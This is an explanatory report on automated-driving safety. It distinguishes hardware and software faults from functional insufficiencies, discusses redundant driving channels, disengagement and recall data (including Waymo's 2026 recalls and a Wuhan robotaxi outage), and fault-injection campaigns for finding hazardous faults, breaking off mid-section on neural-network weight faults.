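# Fault injection and functional insufficiencies in autonomous driving: mitigation within a channel and by redundant channels

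## What a driving channel is, and how faults differ from insufficiencies

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human driver. It can go wrong because of a fault, which means something in it breaks, such as when a memory chip corrupts a number, a plug works loose, or a program hangs. It can also go wrong with every part in working order, because the system as built is not good enough for the situation on the road. This is called a functional insufficiency. For example, a camera system may lose a pedestrian in fog because it can't see well enough in those conditions, even though nothing in it is broken.

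As long as a person supervises the car, that person is the safeguard against both faults and insufficiencies. This supervision ends at Level 3 on the usual 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. Official rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, let the driver disengage from driving only in a car with an automated driving system. Only such a system can manage, without the driver's input, every situation reasonably expected in its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and traffic it was designed for). In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulation for these systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) received the text on July 28 as a draft regulation, provisionally No. 185, with six months for objections.

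### One camera image on its way to the wheels

A driving channel is one complete path from sensors through perception and planning to a proposed trajectory. For example, a channel might take in a camera image of a street with a pedestrian at the curb and use it to propose a trajectory. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) divides a channel's software into two large blocks, the world model and the motion planner.

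The world model is the channel's estimate of where the car is, what surrounds it and how those things will move. Several programs build it. An object detector, often a neural network, finds the pixels that belong to the pedestrian and outputs a box with a position, a size and a label. Sensor fusion merges this box with measurements from the radar and the lidar (a laser scanner). *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) points out that the sensors have different strengths: a camera can pick up the color of a traffic light, a radar can measure speed, and the fusion software can favor the camera in clear weather and the radar in rain. Localization software places the car on the map. Prediction software extends the track of each object into the near future. For the pedestrian at the curb, the result might be a line along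 the sidewalk or across the street.

The motion planner uses the world model to compute a route, then a path, then a trajectory, which is a path with a time or speed attached to every point. It sends setpoints, such as a steering angle and an acceleration, to low-level controllers, which convert them into commands for the actuators (the steering, drive and brakes).

The planner's only information about the street comes from the world model. Some planners come with a formal guarantee that their trajectories are safe, but Hanselaar and colleagues note that this guarantee covers only the objects that perception has found and the movements that prediction has computed. It therefore does not cover a pedestrian who is missing from the world model.

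A car may have several channels, so that one can take over from another. A component called the arbiter decides which channel controls the car. Fu and colleagues draw the boundary of a channel just before the actuators, which all the channels share. The channels may also share sensors.

### Fault, error, failure

FAME's glossary entry *Fault* (2025) defines a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure. FAME contributes to an EU-funded taxonomy of automated driving, and its definition follows ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on the subject. FAME's *Failure* (2025) defines a failure as the end of an intended behavior because a fault has taken effect. An error is a wrong state inside the system that occurs between the fault and the failure.

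A flipped memory bit illustrates all three. Suppose a byte of memory holds the distance to the pedestrian in meters, which is 12, or 00001100 in binary. A stray particle flips the digit worth 64, and the byte now holds 01001100, which is 76. The flipped bit is the fault. The wrong distance becomes an error once the software computes with it. If the perception component then reports to the planner that the pedestrian is 76 meters away, that is a failure, because the component no longer does what its makers intended.

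The same event has different names at different levels. In its guidelines to ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) describes a failure of a component as a fault of the larger system around it. So the failed perception component is a fault of the channel. It may lead the planner to compute a trajectory without braking, which may in turn make the whole car fail. The chain can also stop early, for example if the next camera image overwrites the byte before any program reads it. Only some of the failures that reach the vehicle are hazardous, depending on the surroundings. In ISO's example, a car's sudden jerky movements can cause a crash if they happen while it is starting to cross an intersection.

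Faults differ in how long they last. FAME's entry lists permanent faults, transient ones like the flipped bit, and intermittent ones, which come and go, for instance when a component is about to break down. For the design of a car with several channels, though, their origin matters more. Random hardware faults occur in one chip at one moment. Systematic faults come from a mistake in design or specification, and ISO counts all software faults among them. If a programmer types a minus sign where a plus belongs, every car built with that program has the fault from the first day.

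### When nothing is broken

Fu and colleagues illustrate functional insufficiency with a road test. An automated car is turning right at a T-shaped intersection while a pedestrian walks toward the street. The camera-based perception detects the pedestrian and tracks their movement correctly, but the prediction software does not predict that they will cross. The car therefore does not slow down, and the human driver takes over to avoid a collision. The channel was not capable of predicting this pedestrian's next steps, even though no bit had flipped and no program had crashed.

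The standard for such cases is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", which engineers shorten to SOTIF. ISO (2022) distinguishes two sorts of functional insufficiency. The specification can be insufficient: nobody wrote down that the car must handle a certain situation. Or the performance can be insufficient: the requirement exists, and a sensor or an algorithm falls short of it. Two further terms complete the picture:

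- The **triggering condition** is the circumstance that exposes the insufficiency.
- The **output insufficiency** is the visible wrong result, here a predicted path that does not cross the street.

The triggering condition in the pedestrian's case may have been the walking angle, the posture or something in the background. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that triggering conditions are difficult to pinpoint from videos and displays. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example, in which heavy fog lowers the contrast between an object and its surroundings until a vision system no longer detects the object. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes for it.

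A triggering condition can also arise inside the car. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, an overloaded graphics processor dropped video frames, and objects then went missing from the world model. The processor had no fault but had too much to compute, as it might at a busy intersection.

Writers do not always distinguish functional insufficiencies from output insufficiencies. Van der Ploeg and colleagues call the missed detection in fog a functional insufficiency. Fu and colleagues use the terms more strictly. They call the missed detection an output insufficiency and the vision system's underlying limit, which is present on sunny days too, the functional insufficiency. The stricter usage is useful because an observer can list wrong outputs from a video or a log, but needs to know the system's internals to find the underlying limit.

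### What the two standards cover

According to its vocabulary part (ISO, 2018), the functional safety standard ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including interactions between those systems. It grades the necessary precautions from A to D, with D the most stringent. It does not cover how well a system performs when it works as specified. ISO 21448 covers this for functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms for awareness of their surroundings. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers, but includes driver misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

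The two standards overlap in practice. Van der Ploeg and colleagues explain where, using a model of three kinds of behavior: what safety requires of the car, what the designers specified, and what the finished car does. ISO 21448 covers a gap between the required and the specified behavior. Either standard can cover a gap between the specified and the actual behavior, since a component may depart from its specification because it has failed or because it does not perform well enough.

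Errors made by neural networks are hard to classify as faults or insufficiencies. If a conventional program misses a pedestrian, an engineer can often find and correct the faulty line of code, but a trained network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand may have no such line. Probably no one could write a specification precise enough to define which pedestrians the network may miss. Treating the miss as an insufficiency is then more useful, since replacing the computer with an identical one would not prevent it.

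The third edition of ISO 26262 is expected in 2027, with more guidance on machine learning, according to UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024). ISO lists ISO 21448 as "to be revised".

### Two readings of "FI"

Papers on this subject, including those by Hanselaar and Fu and their colleagues, abbreviate functional insufficiency as "FI". In the neighboring literature on testing and hardware security, "FI" stands for fault injection, the deliberate introduction of faults into a system. Engineers inject faults to test how the system reacts. When an adversary injects them to make the system misbehave, it is called a fault attack.

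Fu and colleagues use "intra-channel FI mitigation techniques" to mean measures inside a single channel, such as sensor fusion, that limit the harm from functional insufficiencies. A reader from the security field could take "FI" to mean fault injection and mistake these measures for defenses against it.

### What a second channel can reveal

A second channel's usefulness depends on whether the problem is a fault or an insufficiency. Suppose a car has two identical channels and a comparator that raises an alarm when their outputs differ. If a flipped bit in one channel changes the distance to a pedestrian from 12 to 76 meters, the other channel still has 12, and the alarm goes off. Pairs of processors have long worked this way in an arrangement called lockstep, where a circuit compares their outputs at every clock cycle. According to ISO's vocabulary, a failure escapes the comparator only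 if both processors fail in exactly the same way. Now suppose the channels encounter the pedestrian whose crossing the software cannot predict. Both run the same prediction software on nearly the same images, and both output a path along the sidewalk. The comparator finds no difference, and the car drives on. Hanselaar and colleagues conclude that pairs of identical channels cannot detect functional insufficiencies.

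A little probability makes the point sharper. The chance that channels A and B are both wrong is

P(A and B wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong, given that A is wrong).

If each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a random fault per hour, and the faults are independent, the chance that both have one in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. The two faults would also have to corrupt the outputs in the same way to escape notice. When both channels share an insufficiency, however, channel B is almost always wrong in the same way as channel A. If A is wrong once in 10,000 hours, both are wrong together about once in 10,000 hours, so the second channel adds cost without protecting against the error. The same is true of software bugs, which are faults by definition but are present in both channels when they run copies of the same software.

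A common-cause failure occurs when one event or root cause makes several elements fail. For example, a faulty power supply can disable both channels if it feeds both. ISO's vocabulary gives a less obvious example, in which a system compares two temperature sensors and reports a fault when their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift in the same direction, their readings can be badly wrong but less than 5 °C apart, so the system reports no fault.

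The remedy is to make the channels heterogeneous, so that they differ in hardware, software, algorithms and possibly sensors. Fu and colleagues cite Mobileye, which has one channel perceive the road with cameras alone and the other with radar and lidar alone. Low sun can dazzle cameras but not radar. Heterogeneity lowers the last factor in the formula, though it is hard to know in advance by how much, and all the channels will still share some insufficiencies.

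Heterogeneity also creates a problem that identical channels do not have. When two different channels disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong, or whether both are, because neither has access to the ground truth. Hanselaar and colleagues therefore call heterogeneity necessary but not sufficient for detecting an insufficiency. Different channels also often disagree for harmless reasons. For example, one may plan to pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, and both plans may be safe.

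### Driving on or stopping

A fail-silent component switches itself off when it detects that it has failed. This is reasonable with a driver at the wheel, but without one, the car keeps moving with nobody steering it. An automated car therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning it can keep driving safely, at least for a while, after a failure. UL Solutions describes this as having enough redundancy to continue after a detected fault, usually through independent hardware.

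The "while" may last only as long as a minimal risk maneuver, an emergency maneuver that brings the car to a stop or another state of acceptable risk. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) lists typical reasons for ending a trip in this way: a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the automated driving system, a departure from the operational design domain, or a human driver who does not respond to a request. In the framework standard for these maneuvers, ISO (2024) names two basic forms, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. (The terminology is shifting. An amendment to the draft UN regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".)

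Stopping is not always safe, however. Hanselaar and colleagues give the example of a car stopped in the fast lane of a highway. Stopping also reduces availability, the share of time or trials in which the system can continue the journey by itself. Availability and safety conflict, since, as Hanselaar and colleagues remark, only a car that takes no part in traffic is certain never to have an accident. But the same error can reduce both. If one channel reports a ghost object, an obstacle that does not exist, and the car brakes hard for it, the car interrupts its journey and the driver behind has to react in time to avoid a collision.

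## How often faults and insufficiencies disturb automated driving

Public records of problems with automated cars include test drivers' reports, videos and recall filings. Few of them show whether something broke (a fault) or a working system was not good enough for the situation (an insufficiency), so researchers have to classify the events afterwards. In a count of Californian test drives from 2021, insufficiencies were about five times as frequent as faults, but the reliability of that ratio depends largely on how the events were classified.

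### Sorting an event

The definitions in the two ISO standards lead to three questions about any event:

1. What was the first wrong output on the way from the sensors to the trajectory?
2. Was any part or program in a state that its designers did not intend, such as a dead chip, a lost connection or code that departs from its specification? If so, the event began with a fault.
3. If everything worked as built, did the specification cover the situation? If not, the specification was insufficient. If it did, the performance was.

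*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives an example of an insufficient specification, in which a highway pilot cannot process uncommon freeway signs because the specification does not include them.

If an error would recur if the scene were replayed on an identical, healthy computer, a random hardware fault did not cause it. The cause could still be a software bug or a functional insufficiency, and only someone with access to the code and the specification can tell which.

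In a simulation by Fu and colleagues, a cyclist quickly crossed the car's path, and Apollo, Baidu's driving software, detected the bicycle only after it had passed. The first wrong output was a world model without the cyclist. Nothing suggests that a component had failed. Another driving program, which also used lidar to detect objects in these tests, detected the cyclist on reaching the crossroad, so timely detection was possible. Any sensible specification for city driving includes cyclists, so this was a performance insufficiency.

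The camera frames that an overloaded graphics processor dropped in the same simulations are harder to classify. The first wrong output is again a missing object. An identical processor would be just as overloaded, so this is not a random hardware fault. If the specification required the computer to process every frame, even at a crowded intersection, the engineers made a design mistake by choosing too small a processor, which ISO 26262 treats as a systematic fault. If nobody specified how crowded a scene the computer must handle, the case belongs under ISO 21448. Fu and colleagues take the latter view.

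However the two cases are classified, a program can detect a missing frame from a gap in the frame numbers, but there was no such gap when Apollo missed the cyclist.

### The California count of 2021

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has collected disengagement reports since 2014. A disengagement is a switch out of automated driving during a test, either because the technology failed or the test driver took over. The companies describe each cause in their own words.

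Fu and colleagues sorted more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021. They counted a fault only where the company clearly stated that hardware, software or something else in the system had failed. By this rule, insufficiencies accounted for 69% of the disengagements and faults for 14%. The remaining 17% include cases they excluded as out of scope, in which the system correctly handed over control by itself and no hazard arose.

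Insufficiencies would still outnumber faults even if many events were misclassified. If all of the remaining 17% were faults, insufficiencies would lead by 69 to 31. If the 17% are left out, about two in five of the events labeled as insufficiencies would have to be faults to produce a tie. That would be a large error, but it is possible, because the rule favors insufficiencies wherever a company did not mention a fault or did not know of one.

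The companies' descriptions are often too vague to identify the underlying cause. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, reproduces a description from a later year of a driver taking over because the car was too close to the edge of the lane. The company gave the cause as "object, lane detection or other issue", which could mean that the camera was broken, the detector was weak or the lane marking had worn away.

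Disengagement counts also depend on who ends the automated driving. Ward cites an analysis of reports up to 2020 in which test drivers initiated 80% of the disengagements, because a maneuver made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. Drivers react to what the car does on the road, so if an error-correcting memory repairs a flipped bit, the driver does not notice and the event is not counted. Fu and colleagues point out that engineers have studied faults for much longer and have effective mechanisms against them. The 14% therefore includes only faults that remained visible in cars already protected against faults, and the low figure does not justify removing that protection.

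Hanselaar and colleagues also name insufficiencies as the main cause of test disengagements, but this adds little independent support because Hanselaar and three of the other researchers worked on both papers. An older study that Fu and colleagues discuss traced most disengagements to machine-learning-based perception and to decision and control software, but did not clearly separate faults from insufficiencies.

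### Sixteen ways to be wrong

Because the written reports gave so little detail, Fu and colleagues also watched 32 road-test videos, which total 10 hours and 17 minutes and show systems from nine brands. Many of the videos show the car's display next to the real street, so a careful viewer can spot differences, such as a traffic light that is at the roadside but missing from the display.

The paper reports 71 driving scenarios with output insufficiencies and classifies 62 of them (87%) as safety-critical, meaning that a collision or another hazard could have followed if the driver had not intervened or if other road users had behaved differently. This criterion is broad, since almost any mistake in traffic becomes dangerous if others behave badly enough.

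The 16 types of output insufficiency derived from the reports and videos fall into four groups, each with its own criterion for what counts as wrong.

| Group | Types | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| World model | wrong position of the car itself; wrong map; missed object; ghost object; wrong position, orientation or size of an object; wrong class of object; wrong drivable area; wrong predicted path of an object | ground truth |
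| Traffic rules | misread sign, light, lane marking or person directing traffic; breach of a rule, such as right of way | traffic rules |
| Motion plan | counter-intuitive plan; indeterminate plan; unsafe trajectory | human intuition |
| Operational design domain | wrong classification of the weather, of the road or of the traffic | ground truth |

World-model and motion-plan errors were the most common in both the reports and the videos. Some of the rarer types look harmless but can lead to further problems. If the system misjudges the weather, it may keep relying on its cameras in light that is too poor for them. A counter-intuitive plan may be safe in itself but still confuse another driver.

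The types also differ in how long they last. A map error lasts as long as the car uses the map, but the car may detect a missed object a moment later. Wrong predictions and counter-intuitive plans concern the future, so an observer can confirm them only by waiting.

The videos cannot establish how often such scenarios occur. Seventy-one scenarios in about ten hours is one every eight or nine minutes, but companies published some of the videos and may have chosen flattering drives, as the paper acknowledges, while private users may have picked dramatic moments. The videos also include Tesla's FSD Beta, which required a supervising driver and so was not strictly an automated driving system. The paper infers that no fault was present when the display showed no warning, so a fault that the car's own monitors missed would not have been counted.

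### After 2021

Ward analyzed the 6,584 disengagements that 21 companies reported in California for 2023. A program grouped the descriptions by shared words, and Ward labeled the groups by hand. The largest group held 3,566 reports. Ward attributes 1,926 of these, or 29% of all disengagements that year, to wrong predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. In the scheme of Fu and colleagues, these disengagements would begin with a wrong predicted path and end with a poor plan.

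These figures fit the pattern from 2021 but do not really confirm it, because Ward did not sort by fault and insufficiency, and one of the groups expressly mixes technical malfunctions with technical limitations. The 6,584 reports also contain only 312 different descriptions, so each text appears about 21 times on average. A single company's stock phrase may account for much of a category.

Such totals also give more weight to developers whose cars disengage often. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists 21 disengagements for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in 628,839 miles of testing in 2020, or one per 29,945 miles. A company with so low a rate adds little to a statewide total in the thousands, even if it drives many miles.

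National crash figures do not separate incidents by cause either. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, recorded 537 incidents with automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Most involved property damage rather than injuries, and several reports can concern the same crash. The rise does not show that the cars became worse, because they also drove much more. An industry association estimated that they had driven 70 million miles in total by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025.

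### Waymo's recalls of 2026

Recall filings cover fewer events but describe them in more detail. In the United States, the manufacturer writes the recall report and NHTSA publishes it, so the stated causes are the manufacturer's own account.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. On April 11 and 19, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it put countermeasures in place. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on June 8 to recall the vehicles.

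In Phoenix, the first wrong output was a failure to recognize the closure signs. In the Bay Area, Waymo says the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Under the second explanation, the first wrong output could have been the motion plan, even if the world model was correct.

The report contains no evidence of broken hardware. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, and seven of them made the same kind of mistake on one day, which independent random faults would almost never produce. A software bug is harder to exclude, and NHTSA (2026) lists the recall under "electrical system" and "software" in its acknowledgment letter. But the remedy looks like a design change, because the new software recognizes construction zones better, ranks them higher among the hazards and slows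 the car when it may be in one.

The failure to recognize a zone is thus most likely a performance insufficiency, and the wrong ranking of hazards an insufficiency of the specification. The ranking would instead be a systematic fault if Waymo's specification had ranked the hazards correctly and a programmer had reversed them by mistake, which only Waymo can check.

By June 29 all of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software, but the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the filings that Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6 Waymo released an update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but three days later three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. California barred Waymo's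 cars from its freeways, Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide, and on November 19 it filed another recall, which covers 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles. No one was hurt in these incidents. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a remedy, and its cars were still off freeways.

Incursions occurred after each of the April countermeasures, the new software in June and the November update. Each step may still have made them rarer, but the filings give no freeway mileage, so nobody outside the company can work out a rate. Replacing a broken part restores a known condition, but as this sequence shows, new software meant to repair an insufficiency has to handle closures that its developers have not seen.

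Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over its vehicles' behavior at intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 界面, reports from NHTSA's entry that 4,488 vehicles with software from before September 17 might stop for an officer's hand signal but not stay stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that one car had followed an officer's directions, something then briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. The obstruction looks like the triggering condition. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and the order to stop still applied. Waymo completed the update for this problem on November 6.

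Two other recalls concern different stages of the driving task. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026), Waymo describes cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down but did not stop. Perception worked, but the response was inadequate. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on before its lights had stopped flashing or its stop arm had folded back, which breaks a traffic rule. This problem, too, seems to have continued after the remedy. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into cars that had passed stopped school buses, most of them after Waymo had installed the update.

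All of these recalls appear to concern insufficiencies, but they do not provide a ratio comparable to the one from 2021, because a recall deals with a defect that many vehicles share. An operator can repair a broken sensor on a single robotaxi at the depot without a recall.

### An outage in Wuhan

Faults can also stop a whole fleet. On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis of Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic across the Chinese city of Wuhan. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026) reports that about 80 to 100 cars stopped, some of them on the city's ring roads, and that there were several rear-end collisions. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu reports at least 100 stopped cars. The police reported no injuries and named a system failure as the preliminary cause.

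According to 数智研究社, the cars had lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. Baidu has not confirmed this in detail. The service resumed in some outer districts in August. As of early September, Baidu had not published the cause of the stoppage, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If the account is right, the event began with a fault, the lost connection. The cars then stopped as designed, which left them stationary in moving traffic. The specification for losing the connection was therefore also insufficient, and a count that gives each event one label would miss either the fault or the insufficiency.

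In the same FintecDaily article, an industry insider compares Wuhan with San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped where they were. For the cars, the dark lights were an external triggering condition, much like fog.

A draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed in June 2026, addresses the weakness that Wuhan exposed. According to a summary by 数智研究社, the draft requires a car to find a reasonable course of action with its onboard system when its connection becomes unstable or its remote assistance fails.

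## Injecting faults to find the dangerous ones

Road records contain only the problems that occurred and that somebody noticed. Fault injection produces problems on purpose. To learn how a car reacts when it loses a data connection, as the cars in Wuhan apparently did, an engineer can safely cut the connection in a simulator and repeat the test in different traffic. There are too many possible faults to test them all, because a driving computer holds billions of bits and any of them can flip at any moment of a journey. Almost all of these flips are harmless, so much of the research is about choosing which faults to inject.

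### Planning a campaign

Engineers call a planned series of injections a campaign. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran campaigns on two driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and NVIDIA's DriveAV. A plan like theirs involves five choices:

1. The fault model defines what goes wrong. It may be a flipped bit, a value stuck at its maximum, sensor data that arrive late or not at all, or a wrong output from a whole module. Jha and colleagues used single and double bit flips and 41 kinds of wrong output, such as full throttle or an obstacle that vanishes from the world model. They only doubled or halved positions and speeds, because the software might have recognized wilder values as errors.
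2. The place can be a processor register, a weight in a neural network or a variable in the driving software.
3. The moment and the duration matter as much as the place. Jha and colleagues corrupted either a single camera frame or 10 to 100 frames in a row. The *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) corrupts high-level route commands instead, and activates its faults near checkpoints and restricted zones, where a wrong command does most damage.
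4. The driving scenario supplies the road and the traffic. Jha and colleagues simulated three freeway scenarios with DriveAV and three urban ones with Apollo.
5. The criterion for harm separates dangerous results from merely wrong ones. Here a hazard meant that the car came within 1 meter of the nearest obstacle in its path, or strayed more than 0.8 meters from the center of its lane.

Simulations vary from run to run, so a campaign also needs "golden runs" without any fault. Jha and colleagues drove each scenario 50 times without faults and saw no hazard. Faults should be judged by their effect on the driving, not just on the software. Some of the bit flips Jha and colleagues injected made DriveAV misclassify an object, but none of these misclassifications changed a throttle, brake or steering command.

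### From the chip to the world model

Engineers can inject a fault at several levels between the physical chip and a module's final output. Injecting it closer to the chip is generally more realistic, but slower and harder to control.

| Level | Realism | Speed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chip in a particle beam | highest, since the beam hits every part of the chip | real time, but only at a beam facility | very little |
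| Simulated circuit | high | can take hours for one layer of a neural network | exact register and clock cycle |
| Registers of a real processor | medium; skips the circuit's own masking of faults | fast enough for whole drives | chosen instruction and bit |
| Variables and weights in the software | lower; ignores how the chip computes them | fast | any variable, given access to the code |
| Module outputs | ignores the cause of the error altogether | fast | exact and easy to interpret |

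Beam tests yield realistic error rates, but *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that they do not show which part of the hardware or software contributed most to the errors. Simulating the circuits does show this, but it takes time. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) needed 1 hour and 16 minutes to simulate a complete chip computing the first layer of one image-recognition network, but 6 seconds to simulate only the chip's grid of multipliers.

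Tools such as NVBitFI flip bits in registers while a program runs on an ordinary graphics processor. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports that this can be orders of magnitude faster than simulating the processor's internals. To inject faults into variables, Jha and colleagues linked a small library into the driving software and manually marked which variables to corrupt. They noticed no difference in running time.

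*Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) finds that most reliability studies of neural networks inject faults into software because it is easy and fast, and neglect the resulting inaccuracy. Tonetto and colleagues measured this inaccuracy by injecting nearly 42 million faults into ten image-recognition networks. On average, faults in software variables changed the network's answer in 2.98% of cases, compared with 0.55% for faults in the simulated circuit. Many circuit faults disappear before they reach the software, for instance when the chip multiplies a corrupted weight by zero. The two rates differed by a factor of 1.6 to 11, depending on the network, so no single factor would correct the software figures.

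Software injection can also make a fault look too mild. One flipped control bit in the circuit can corrupt a whole column of multipliers, whereas a typical software injection changes a single number. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) cites a survey reporting that some failures in the flow of execution do not appear at the software level at all. Fault rates from prototypes on programmable test chips do not carry over directly to the finished chip either, according to *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026).

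### Why random injection finds little

Jha and colleagues first injected randomly chosen faults and found no hazards in about 5,000 experiments over several weeks. The experiments included 2,400 bit flips in the graphics processor that ran DriveAV. Of these, 1.9% changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% crashed or froze the software.

One reason is that a driving system recomputes its commands from new sensor data many times a second, so a brief error has little time to move the car. Sensor fusion and tracking also dampen errors in perception, and the controller smooths sudden changes in the commands. At most moments of a drive, a brief mistake is harmless anyway, such as a short burst of throttle on an empty road.

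Longer faults are more dangerous. In one run, Jha and colleagues held Apollo's throttle at its maximum for 30 frames, or about 4 seconds, and the car no longer had time to stop. In a similar DriveAV run where the fault occurred at a different moment, the car braked afterwards and compensated for the extra speed.

A clean result from random injection is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that a share p of all possible faults is hazardous. The chance that 1,000 random picks all turn out harmless is then (1 − p)^1000. This chance drops to 5% when

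p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If 1,000 trials are all harmless, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of the faults are hazardous, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 3 million harmless trials. At nine minutes each, the length of an Apollo run in this study, those trials would take one simulator 51 years.

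### Choosing faults with a Bayesian network

The alternative is to predict which faults will be hazardous and simulate only those. Jha and colleagues based their prediction on a quantity they call the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop.

Here d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe as long as δ is positive. In one example from the paper, a car is accelerating on a highway at 33.5 m/s when another driver cuts in, and δ shrinks from 20 meters to 2. If a fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, δ becomes negative and braking can no longer prevent the crash. A few seconds earlier, when δ was 20 meters, the same fault would have reduced it but left it positive.

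To find such combinations, the method needs a quick estimate of δ after a fault. It uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with arrows for their influences on one another and a probability distribution for each variable. The arrows follow the data flow of the driving software, from the world model through the planned commands to the car's motion, over three successive time steps. Jha and colleagues trained the network on golden runs and on runs with random faults. The search then goes through a golden run frame by frame:

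1. Set one variable to its faulty value, for example "no obstacle". The method also cuts the arrows that lead into this variable, since the fault and not the traffic has now determined its value.
2. Compute the most likely position, speed and heading of the car one step later.
3. Calculate the stopping distance from these values, assuming an emergency stop.
4. Keep the fault if δ was positive without it and is zero or negative with it.

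Only the remaining faults go into the driving simulator. In the three Apollo scenarios, the search selected 561 faults in less than 4 hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard in simulation, almost always a collision with a pedestrian. The faults clustered in 68 of 7,200 scenes, such as when a pedestrian first entered the world model or when the car began to brake. The most frequent targets were the throttle value, the input to the controller and the class of an obstacle after sensor fusion. One scenario had no critical scenes because no other vehicle drove in the car's lane.

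Simulating all 41 faults in all 2,400 scenes of one scenario would have taken 615 days. Jha and colleagues report a speedup of 3,690, which they get by dividing this time by the 4 hours their method took to select faults. Simulating the selected faults took about 54 more hours. With both steps and all three scenarios included, the method was about 760 times as fast as an exhaustive search, not counting the random injections needed for training.

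Of the faults the search selected, 82% were hazardous, but nobody simulated the faults it did not select, so the number of hazardous faults it missed is unknown. The 460 confirmed hazards are about one in 640 of the 295,200 possible faults in these scenarios. If no others exist, a tester who drew 1,000 faults at random from the same pool would have about a one in five chance of finding none of the 460 and reporting a perfect result.

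### Searching a network's weights

Unlike a brief error in a register, a flipped bit in a neural network's weights stays in memory and affects every image until the software reloads the weight. *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, 2024) tests such faults on Learning by Cheating, a research program that drives by itself, and on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance product that requires a supervising driver. Each fault flips two bits in one weight, because standard error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but can only detect two, not repair them.

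OpenPilot's network has 5.8 million weights of 32 bits each, so it has about 2.9 billion pairs of bits that share a weight. Schmedding and colleagues list twice as many because they count each pair in both orders. Even if 1,000 random trials had found no hazardous pairs, more than 8 million could still have existed.

To narrow the search, they ranked the weights by a score based on a Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a function near a point:

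importance = (gradient × weight)².

The gradient measures how sensitive the network's error is to a small change in the weight. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives an estimate of how much the error would change if the weight were zero. A computer can calculate this score for every weight from recorded driving footage, without simulating a drive for each weight.

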